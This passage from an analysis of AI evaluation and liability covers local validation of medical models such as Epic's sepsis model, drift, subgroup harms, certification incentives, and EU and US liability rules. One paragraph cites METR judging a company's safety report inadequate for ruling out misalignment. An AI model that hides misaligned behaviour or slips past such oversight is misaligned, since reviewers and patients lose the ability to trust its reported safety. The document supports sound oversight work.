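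*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026), which argues for local evaluation of medical AI, cites the case as an example of a model tested on a different population from the one it would serve. According to Singh, the two teams mainly disagreed about what counted as a right answer and when a warning was still useful. Their results could therefore have differed even at the hospitals that supplied Epic's data.

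The timing of predictions matters because the Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability may have come from doctors who already suspected sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a study by Kamran and colleagues in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers kept only predictions made before treatment began. Other outside tests gave higher results, up to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

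### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each customer can train on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained the new version locally. The new version performed better than the original at every site, but its performance still varied among them.

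| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Michigan would catch far fewer than 60 per cent of the cases in the study if it used Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory's staff would face many more alerts at Michigan's threshold of 14.

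The last column shows the effect of workflow. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they draw blood and run the test. The study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. The model could give no usable warning for them, so a hospital assessing how much the model will help its patients should count them as missed. With those patients counted, the model caught about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54 per cent at Emory, instead of 60 per cent at both.

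Clinicians in this study saw the alerts, which may have led them to order more antibiotics and cultures. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, avoided this problem with the second version. Before deciding whether to use it, the group had the software store its scores for 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing them to staff.

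Dutta and colleagues then compared the same scores with three common definitions of sepsis. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. The AUROC also depended on where the patients were. For predicting sepsis within eight hours under the definition used in training, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

Even a local average can badly mislead a hospital that plans to use the alerts on its wards. Under that definition, the AUROC was 0.89 across whole hospital visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In 68 per cent of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home. These patients rarely had sepsis, and including so many low-risk people makes ranking easier.

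### Why no prediction model is validated for good

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that people should expect such differences. Patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, so one successful outside test shows only how the model performed in one place and period. They also question some journals' requirement that papers presenting a new model include an outside validation, because this rule encourages researchers to report the one setting where the model did well.

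The share of patients who have a disease can differ between settings. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26 per cent of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10 per cent at other centres. Patients in one place may also resemble each other more, which makes it harder to rank them by risk. When researchers tested 104 heart disease models on new data, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the fall came from patients being more alike.

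Differences in measurement can be harder to notice. A model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned which scanners and orders go with fractures, and the scanner would provide no clue at a hospital that has only one. Better measurements can also make a model perform worse if it was trained on cruder ones.

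EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk as time passed. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, its average prediction in 2001 was 5.6 per cent, when 4.1 per cent of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6 per cent, and 2.8 per cent died. The predicted rate had risen from about 1.4 times the true rate to 2.7 times. Yet the model remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

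Van Calster and colleagues concede that good results from dozens of varied locations would be reassuring, though they would not guarantee good results at the next one. They are right to object to the label "validated", but evidence from earlier settings still has some value. They note that a model's ranking usually holds up better in a new setting than its probabilities do. Their argument also concerns predictions from data, not formal proofs. If Lean has verified that a program enforces a dose limit, that proof remains valid when the program moves from the wards to the kidney unit, although the limit itself may be wrong there.

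### Different checkers and hostile users

Checking can also get worse when a hospital moves a model to a new site, even if the model performs as well as before. Suppose pharmacists checked the dose lines during the original tests, but at the new site a nurse with only the drug's label checks them at night. If the nurse accepts 30 per cent of wrong lines and the pharmacists accepted 10 per cent, the residual error rate at night triples to 1.6 per cent, even if the model still errs on 5 per cent of lines. A law firm faces the same problem when it moves citation-checking software from Canada, which has a free and nearly complete database of judgments, to a country where judgments are hard to obtain.

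Tests on accidental errors give little evidence about how the system handles deliberate attempts to make it fail. Suppose the hospital puts the dosing model on a website where patients enter their own details. Someone who wants more of an addictive painkiller can change the weight or the symptoms and try again. If each attempt at an excessive dose had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past the checker, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, in ten attempts and 90 per cent in twenty-two. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who learns from each rejection may need fewer. Before the move, the hospital should limit the number of attempts, take the weight from its own records, and pay someone to try to defeat the checker.

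### When similar tasks give opposite results

A worker can change the setting by giving the AI a different task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran the consultants' experiment that Konrad and colleagues rely on, with 758 people at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on 18 tasks around inventing and marketing a shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1 per cent faster and got higher marks for quality.

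The others had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Consultants without AI were right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent for those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent for those who were also trained to use it. The drop of 19 percentage points combines the two AI groups. The training may have increased consultants' trust in the tool, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

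Graders who did not know the right answer also rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. They rated the consultants who had used AI higher, even when those consultants' answers were wrong. A manager who had learned from the shoe tasks to judge AI-assisted work by how well it read would therefore have checked answers to the brand problem poorly.

The researchers designed that problem so that GPT-4 would struggle, and they tested it beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that AI can help with one task and hurt on another that seems about as hard, but not how often this happens. The model dates from April 2023, and current ones might solve the problem easily, but anyone using them still has to find out where they fail.

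The effect of AI advice can depend on the user as well as the task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya in which AI advice helped high performers, but low performers tended to do worse when they followed it.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to move

A sepsis model takes a fixed set of inputs and produces one kind of score, so its developers can at least list the hospitals and wards where people might use it. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose language model. If a hospital group used one for 20 tasks in 10 departments and 5 languages, for 4 broad groups of patients, it would have 4,000 combinations to check. At 3,000 tests each, that would take 12 million tests, and staff would soon use the model for new tasks that those tests didn't cover.

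A model's error rate can change when only the place named in a question changes. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, gave three leading models from late 2024 the same 100 everyday legal problems, set in turn in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had to name the exact provision that applied and summarise it, and two lawyers compared the summaries with the law. The lawyers found errors in 45 per cent of the answers for Los Angeles, 55 per cent for London and 61 per cent for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as citing a neighbouring subsection, but the share of serious errors also rose across the three cities, from 24 to 37 to 46 per cent.

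Error rates could differ widely within one city. For Sydney, all 32 answers that cited the state's tenancy law contained an error, compared with 39 per cent of those that cited Australia's national employment law. Curran and colleagues suggest that models are trained on less text about the laws of smaller places, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training data. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but a tenants' advice service in Sydney would still learn little from a test in Los Angeles.

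*Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues against the idea that a general-purpose model merits a general-purpose evaluation, because needs, data and even the definition of benefit vary with the setting. That goes a little too far, since a supplier's broad tests can reveal weaknesses that would matter almost anywhere, and no hospital has the resources to repeat them all. These tests can rule a model out, but they can't establish that it suits a particular ward.

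Konrad and colleagues would approve a model only for a specific use, and they propose measuring what share of the requests in a system's logs falls within that use. If that share drops from 98 to 90 per cent in a month, staff have started using the system for something nobody has checked.

### Deciding what carries over

Before the kidney unit uses the dosing model, the hospital can write down the old and new contexts side by side and then review its evidence item by item.

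| Evidence from the general wards | When it carries over to the kidney unit |
|---|---|
| A proof that the blocking program enforces its dose limits | If the code is identical and the limits suit the unit's patients and drugs |
| The model's ranking of patients by risk | Often, if the patients and measurements are similar, but a quick test is needed |
| The model's probabilities and alarm thresholds | Seldom, so the unit needs its own |
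| The model's overall error rate | Only if the mix of cases is the same |
| The checker's error rates | If it faces the same kinds of error with the same records, staff and time |

The next step is a local test in which, as at Mass General Brigham, the software runs on the unit's real patients without showing its output to staff, while pharmacists determine the right doses separately. The test should also record how often the model or the checker is missing an input it needs, such as a recent kidney test result, and count those cases either as errors or separately as patients the system can't serve.

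If the model ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, the hospital can recalibrate it. In EuroSCORE's figures for 2011, the average predicted risk was 7.6 per cent, which gives odds of 0.076/0.924, or 0.082. The observed rate was 2.8 per cent, which gives odds of 0.029. As a rough correction, a hospital could multiply every patient's odds by 0.029/0.082, or about 0.35, which wouldn't change the order of the patients. A predicted risk of 20 per cent, with odds of 0.25, would become about 8 per cent. A single factor isn't enough if the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low, and either way the hospital has to test the new probabilities on fresh cases. The same applies to alarm thresholds and to the cut-offs used in conformal prediction.

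### Examining subgroups

An overall improvement can hide harm to a minority. Suppose an update cuts the dosing model's error rate from 3 to 1 per cent for patients with healthy kidneys but raises it from 23 to 30 per cent for those with failing kidneys. On the general wards, the overall error rate falls from 5 to 3.9 per cent, so the update looks like a success. In the kidney unit, the overall rate rises from 20 to about 25.7 per cent. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, warn that overall accuracy can obscure such differences, and that the choice of subgroups determines which ones people see.

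*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, describes a triage system that was right for 78.5 per cent of adults but only 67.1 per cent of children. It also cites a COVID-19 model that discriminated well among Asian patients but poorly among White patients. The group for which a system performs worse isn't always the one people expect, so a hospital should check obvious groupings, such as age and sex, as well as those its hazard analysis suggests.

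The result of a check also depends on what the system is compared with. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* found that well-established medical models often outperformed human practitioners, but not for disadvantaged groups, including patients in lower-middle-income countries. In those countries, the models were not significantly worse than the local practitioners. That may justify using the models where doctors are scarce, but the paper warns that matching poor local care doesn't make a model adequate.

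### Changes that require a new check

People can agree more easily on what will trigger a new check before anyone has a reason to avoid one. Konrad and colleagues ask for documented thresholds, a named person who decides, and a record of how quickly that person acts once a threshold is crossed. Surveillance after release can reveal that performance has changed, but the hospital knows about many changes in advance and can act on those before they harm anyone.

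| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model, or new instructions for it | The local test, the subgroups and the checker's error rates |
| A new laboratory method or scanner | Error rates and calibration on results from the new equipment |
| A different mix of patients | The residual error rate and the affected subgroups |
| A new drug label, guideline or law | The checker's rules and the reference answers |
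| New staffing or less time per check | The reviewers' catch rate |
| Access for the public or other outsiders | Resistance to deliberate manipulation |
| A fixed period, such as a year, with no known change | A fresh random sample |

The last row is included because slow drift has no obvious starting date. EuroSCORE's predictions gradually became less accurate as surgery and anaesthesia improved. Weekly measurements in Dutta and colleagues' study showed no drift, but they covered less than six months.

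Some changes don't need the full procedure, because a hospital that requires 3,000 new cases after every small update will end up skipping either the updates or the checks. When a hospital replaces its ward scales with others of the same kind, for example, a few comparison weighings are enough.

### What small hospitals and firms can afford

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a survey of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models. Only 61 per cent had evaluated accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had looked for bias. Well-resourced hospitals did so more often than rural ones and those in deprived areas.

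Part of the reason is that a small hospital needs as many test cases as a large one. Checking 3,000 dose lines at four minutes each takes 200 hours, or $12,000 at $60 an hour. Spread over a year's output, that is 16 cents a line for a hospital that produces 200 lines a day and $3.29 a line for one that produces ten. The smaller hospital would also have to wait 300 days to collect the cases.

Collecting enough cases to validate a system takes longer when the condition is rare. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group, such as the patients with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the two smallest hospitals together had only 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the broadest of the three definitions, and only 19 under the narrowest.

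A small hospital can still test for a large rise in the model's error rate. Suppose it checks 50 dose lines and stops if seven or more are wrong. If the error rate is still 5 per cent, the hospital has only about a 1 per cent chance of stopping needlessly. If the rate has risen to 20 per cent, it has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The test takes a pharmacist about three hours and twenty minutes. It can't establish that the system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the pharmacist would have to keep checking every line while the evidence accumulated. Similar hospitals could pool their cases to estimate the error rate, and each could run its own 50-line test to check whether it resembles the rest.

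Small firms may have more trouble finding something to check AI outputs against than finding time to check them. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. The workers seldom found drafting difficult, but they struggled to make an AI draft reliable enough to send to a client. Outputs often didn't fit local institutions, regulations or ways of speaking. When the AI's references were unreliable, workers had to work out where a claim came from, or replace it with local sources and their own knowledge. Some gave up on AI for a task when fixing the draft took more effort than it was worth.

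The interviews don't measure how often this happened, they cover tools from 2023, and the researchers don't treat the firms as typical of either country. But the problem they describe affects both the model and the checker. Where there is little local material online, a model may make more errors, and the person checking it has fewer sources to catch them with. If the model errs on 20 per cent of outputs instead of 5, and the checker accepts 30 per cent of the wrong ones instead of 10, then 7.1 per cent of the accepted outputs are wrong, about 13 times the share on the hospital's general wards.

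## Deciding who must prove what

A small hospital that can't collect 3,000 test cases may still want to use the dosing model. Whether it is allowed to, and who pays if the model injures a patient, depends on the burden of proof, a phrase people use for three separate things. Before use, someone has to supply evidence that the system is good enough. After harm, someone has to persuade a court that the system was or wasn't to blame. When evidence is missing, a default rule determines whether the system may run and who bears the loss.

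Suppose the supplier tested the model on 3,000 patients, none of whom had failing kidneys, and a patient with failing kidneys then receives a double dose. A regulator could have refused approval until the supplier tested the model on such patients. In court, the patient may have to prove that the model's suggestion caused the injury, although the supplier holds the logs. If the supplier has deleted them, neither side can prove much, and whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

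The table compares five ways of allocating these burdens.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the evidence | Who checks it | Who can be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | The supplier, and through the price its customers | A regulator | The regulator, if the supplier chooses what to show |
| Assurance case | The supplier or the deployer | Internal or outside reviewers | The people who write the case, if they look only for support |
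| Independent certification | Usually the supplier | A certifier | Buyers, if the certifier is lenient |
| Liability | Both sides in a lawsuit | A court, after the harm | The court, if records are missing |
| Contract terms | Whoever the contract names | Often nobody until there is a dispute | The party that knows less about the system |

Each arrangement needs an accountable person or organisation. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) points out that a colleague who signs off a change can be questioned and sanctioned, whereas an AI agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility. If the ward lets an AI checker clear doses, the hospital has to name the person responsible for them.

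### The cost of waiting for evidence

Requiring evidence before use causes delay, which can also harm patients. Suppose staff now make 200 dosing errors a year, and a proper test of the model takes six months. The model would make 73 errors a year if it works as promised, but 1,000 if it has an undiscovered flaw.

If the hospital waits, it should expect 100 errors in those six months. If it starts at once, it should expect about 37 with a sound model and 500 with a flawed one. The expected number of errors is the same for both choices when the chance of a flaw is about 14 per cent, and waiting is safer when the chance is higher.

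If monitoring revealed the flaw within a month and the hospital then went back to its old method, a flawed model would lead to about 167 errors over the six months instead of 500, and the break-even chance would rise to 49 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that the evidence a decision needs depends on how much harm could occur before anyone notices a mistake, and on whether recovery is possible.

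These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful and require an estimate of the chance of a flaw, which a supplier has an incentive to understate. Running the model on real patients' data without using its outputs in their care avoids the risk of relying on a flawed model, but no one benefits from the model in the meantime.

### High-risk duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, document the system, provide for human oversight and monitor performance after release. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

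Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The leasing trade body Leaseurope (2026) reports that AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028. Dosing software that counts as a high-risk medical device would have the later date, though EU medical device law already requires separate evidence.

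Because of the postponement, a supplier that lacks the evidence the Act will require can still sell a recruitment tool until those dates, subject to other laws. Even afterwards, most suppliers of stand-alone systems will assess their own compliance without an outside body. An employer buying a recruitment tool should therefore ask to see the supplier's tests and not treat its compliance declaration as an independent assessment.

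### Assurance cases

An assurance case makes the supplier or deployer set out why the evidence supports the claim. The ward's case might begin like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes a dose outside the label's range in at most 1 per cent of lines | Pharmacists found 18 such doses in 3,000 random lines, which gives an upper bound of 0.9 per cent | Has the supplier updated the model since? |
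| The blocking program misses at most 5 per cent of those doses | It caught all 60 wrong doses in a test | Did the testers plant easy errors? |
| Every dose goes through the blocking program | Staff tried to enter doses by other routes and failed | What happens when a doctor telephones an urgent order? |

A reviewer can challenge any line of this table. For example, if doctors phone orders directly to nurses, the ward would be unprotected even if the first two claims were true.

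The hospital's case must be about the model's use on a particular ward, not the model alone. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US aviation regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A model's supplier can likewise contribute evidence to the hospital's case but can't complete it.

The people who write a case usually want the system approved, and Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. They recommend recording every doubt and either answering it or openly accepting it as a remaining risk. Someone can also argue in a *counter-case* that the system is unsafe.

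Reviewers also ask how much a piece of evidence adds, and whether it would support the opposite claim equally well. Suppose they start out 50 per cent confident that the model is good enough. If 99 per cent of good models pass a medical exam, but so do 90 per cent of bad ones, a pass raises their confidence only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or 52 per cent. If 90 per cent of good models and 5 per cent of bad ones pass a test on the ward's own patients, a pass raises it to 95 per cent, so one local test may be worth more than many exam results.

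Full cases are long and expensive, so the effort should match the stakes. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a cut-down version for household devices such as fridges. For large cases, they suggest that evaluators write a short statement for users. On the ward, this statement could be a single page listing the patients the case covers and what to do about everyone else.

### Certification and its incentives

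Few buyers can evaluate an assurance case themselves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent certification could give them a signal they can use. It compares the current AI market to what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad and so won't pay extra for good ones. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 per cent thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

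Suppose hospitals would pay $100,000 for a carefully tested system and $40,000 for a carelessly tested one, and half the systems on sale are of each kind. If hospitals can't tell them apart, they will pay at most the average, $70,000. If a carefully tested system costs $80,000 to supply, careful suppliers lose money and leave the market. Hospitals then expect only carelessly tested systems and pay $40,000.

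Publishing test results doesn't fully solve this. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue a list of them. A rival that publishes little avoids this risk, and buyers have no way to verify what either company says.

A $10,000 certificate could let the careful supplier make a profit, by spending $90,000 in all and selling for $100,000. But the certifier may also pass careless systems by mistake. If it passes every careful system and 30 per cent of the careless ones, a certified system is worth about $86,000 on average, and the careful supplier loses money again. This happens in the example whenever the certifier passes more than a fifth of careless systems.

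Certifiers have a reason to be lenient when suppliers choose and pay them, because strict ones lose customers. A regulator or a group of buyers could weaken this incentive by assigning certifiers at random, paying them a fixed fee from a common fund and having a second certifier repeat some of the work. The regulator or buyers should also publish how many deliberately flawed test systems each certifier passes.

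Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to verify benefits in real use as well as the absence of harm. Buyers would learn more from this than from a benchmark score. It would also take longer and cost more, and a benefit found in one hospital may not appear in another. A useful certificate would state the context of use and expire when that context changes.

### What independent reviewers need

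How much an outside reviewer can find out depends on access. Suppose the dosing model's supplier rates the risk of a serious overdose as low in a published safety report, partly because its monitoring catches wrong doses quickly. The report describes five wrong doses, all caught within a day. Citing patient privacy, the supplier leaves out three others that came to light only when nurses complained.

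METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities stops being valid as the models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

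The reviewer should also explain why the risk is low. If the main reason is that hospitals use the model only for mild drugs, the conclusion no longer holds once they start using it for dangerous ones.

Reviewers need more than access. In guidance first issued in 2011, US bank regulators asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge" by people with the right incentives, competence and influence. Influence means the bank has to respond when a reviewer finds a problem. A pharmacist who reviews the dosing model for the hospital would need the complete logs, the freedom to choose which cases to examine, and the authority to have the model switched off. Even an honest and capable reviewer may approve a bad system if the supplier picks the cases.

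### The EU's new product liability rules

An injured person normally has the burden of proof. The law firm CMS explains that claimants must prove that a defective product caused their damage, which is difficult when the product is complex. The European Union (2024) has eased that burden in its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless.

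Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that first go on sale or into service from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Rules from 1985 still cover older products. They would cover a dosing program that went on sale in 2025, unless it was later modified substantially enough to count as a new product.

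Suppose the program is new, and a patient with failing kidneys is injured by a double dose. A claim against the manufacturer could go as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the kidney result, the dose given and the drug's label.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests and logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
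3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the program was defective.
4. If the patient still faces "excessive difficulties" because the technology is complex, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the patient shows that what it presumes is likely.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after it is sold. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. That could matter for the blocking program, because a manufacturer that sells it as protection against overdoses will find it hard to argue that missing one is normal.

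The legal publisher Chambers says someone injured by an AI system should not have to explain exactly how it works. Courts, like licensing boards, can therefore assign responsibility without a full account of the mechanism. The law firm Freshfields warns that judges may be too quick to find a case excessively difficult and skip the evidence. The right to rebut gives manufacturers some protection, and those with good test records will find it easiest to use.

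The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the defendant has. A manufacturer that never tested the program on patients with failing kidneys has no such results to hand over. A court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the AI Act's high-risk duties could supply such rules. Those duties have been postponed, which leaves a gap of about a year for stand-alone systems and 20 months for systems embedded in products. Other product-safety laws fill part of this gap, especially in medicine.

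Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This would be a weak defence for an AI company in the ward case, because a simple test with kidney patients would have exposed the error, even if nobody understood the model well enough to predict it. Member states can restrict this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

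### Which countries have adopted the rules

The 27 member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven at an early stage. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Hausding (2026) reports in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the German parliament scheduled a vote on modernising product liability law for 8 October. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the bill passed that week. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament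 on 4 December.

If a state is late in transposing the Directive into national law, an injured person generally can't enforce it directly against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. An Austrian patient injured in January could therefore face a harder case than a German patient with the same injury.

Countries may also implement the Directive differently. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might help claimants. Courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows that wording.

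### Losses left to contracts and fault

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so contract terms often decide who bears those. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. A client who accepts such terms without seeing the agent's error rate takes on a risk that only the bank can estimate.

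Companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the Directive, but they can agree on how to divide the cost among themselves. The hospital's contract with its supplier could, for instance, specify who pays for new tests after an update. It should also give the hospital access to test results and logs, notice of every change, and the right to return to the previous version. Without those terms, the hospital may be unable to show what happened, even when the supplier is at fault.

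A patient who sues the hospital itself usually has to prove carelessness under national law, because the Directive is aimed mainly at manufacturers and others in the supply chain. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted liability rules back. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

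That reply doesn't deal with compensation. The AI Act tells companies what to do and lets authorities penalise them, but a rejected job applicant can't use it to claim damages. Supporters of a new law, for their part, have to decide how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a model, a difficulty Jahangir (2026) raises with one of them in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

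### Credit, hiring and sentencing in the United States

US law gives people very different ways to challenge a decision made with an algorithm. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said this rule applied equally to lenders that use complex algorithms, but it later withdrew the statement. Konrad and colleagues note that the statement was only guidance, and the law and regulation behind it still require reasons.

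Suppose the reason is "income too low" and the lender has recorded $3,000 a month instead of $30,000. The applicant can spot the mistake at once and ask for a correction. If the figure is right, the reason does little to help the applicant judge whether the model weighs income sensibly.

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a recent bias audit, a summary of the audit is public and candidates have received notice. The audit compares selection rates between groups. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 18/30, or 0.6.

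The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws may forbid its use. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, and a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1. Konrad and colleagues point out that a group average gives a rejected applicant no real way to challenge the decision.

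Criminal sentencing offers the weakest protection of the three. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected to a judge's use of COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, partly because its maker kept the method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score, but not to let it decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing the score to carry warnings about its limits.

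When evidence was missing, the default was therefore to use the score with a warning. The warning doesn't let a defendant test the calculation. Judges may also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, as the mammogram experiment suggests. A court could reverse the default by excluding any score that the defence's own expert has not had a chance to examine.

### Verification Coverage

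Konrad and colleagues propose a single metric for reporting such gaps, *Verification Coverage*. It has six components, and they apply it to five fields. The last column below gives their scores for US medicine.

| Component | What to look for | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | The share of requests that fall within the approved use | High |
| Verifier strength | A check for each output, and evidence that it still works as models improve | High |
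| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures after release | Low |
| Accountability clarity | A named party responsible for the system | High |
| Contestability | A route of appeal, with its response times and outcomes | Medium |
| Revocation readiness | Thresholds for withdrawal, a named decision-maker and the time taken to act | Medium |

The formula gives each component a value *v* of 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result for a deployment *d* is the lowest of the six:

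VC(*d*) = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄, *v*₅, *v*₆)

A single 0 is enough to withhold permission, so a supplier cannot use excellent test results to make up for the lack of an appeal process.

The formula takes only yes or no, while the table uses high, medium and low, and Konrad and colleagues don't say how to convert one into the other. If medium counts as yes, medicine's values are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. If it counts as no, they are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The minimum is 0 either way because monitoring is 0, but an equally weighted average would be 83 per cent under the first reading and 50 per cent under the second.

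Each of the five fields has at least one low score, so if low means no, the rule would withhold permission in all of them. It would then be useless for ranking the fields, but it would still identify what to fix. The scores describe the rules around AI in each field, not particular systems, so a hospital with a good surveillance plan could earn a 1 for monitoring even though medicine as a whole scores low.

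Konrad and colleagues assigned the scores themselves and call them illustrative, and other people might score the fields differently. The high score for medicine's verifiers rests partly on the FDA's decision-support guidance, which doesn't require developers to measure how many errors clinicians catch. Before anyone uses the table to make decisions, independent raters should score the same fields separately and report where they differ.

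A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how good each component is. A hospital that checked 50 doses and one that checked 3,000 could both score 1 for verifier strength. The metric works best as a checklist of required components, reported with the residual error rate and the number of cases used to calculate it.

The rule still lets a named person use the system as an aid where no workable check exists, as with parole forecasts. *Loomis* shows the weakness of that exception, since a judge can be legally responsible for a sentence without being able to test the risk score. If nobody can check the output, the organisation should have to show that people decide better with it than without it.

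### Openly distributed models

Approval is harder to enforce when anyone can download a model and run it without the developer's knowledge. Konrad and colleagues answer that whoever builds the model into consequential work has the duty to verify, though they concede that this duty is harder to police.

The Product Liability Directive divides responsibility in a similar way. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that sells a dosing program built on such a model is liable for defects in the whole product. The directive also counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a hospital that builds its own program from a free model may take on a manufacturer's duties.

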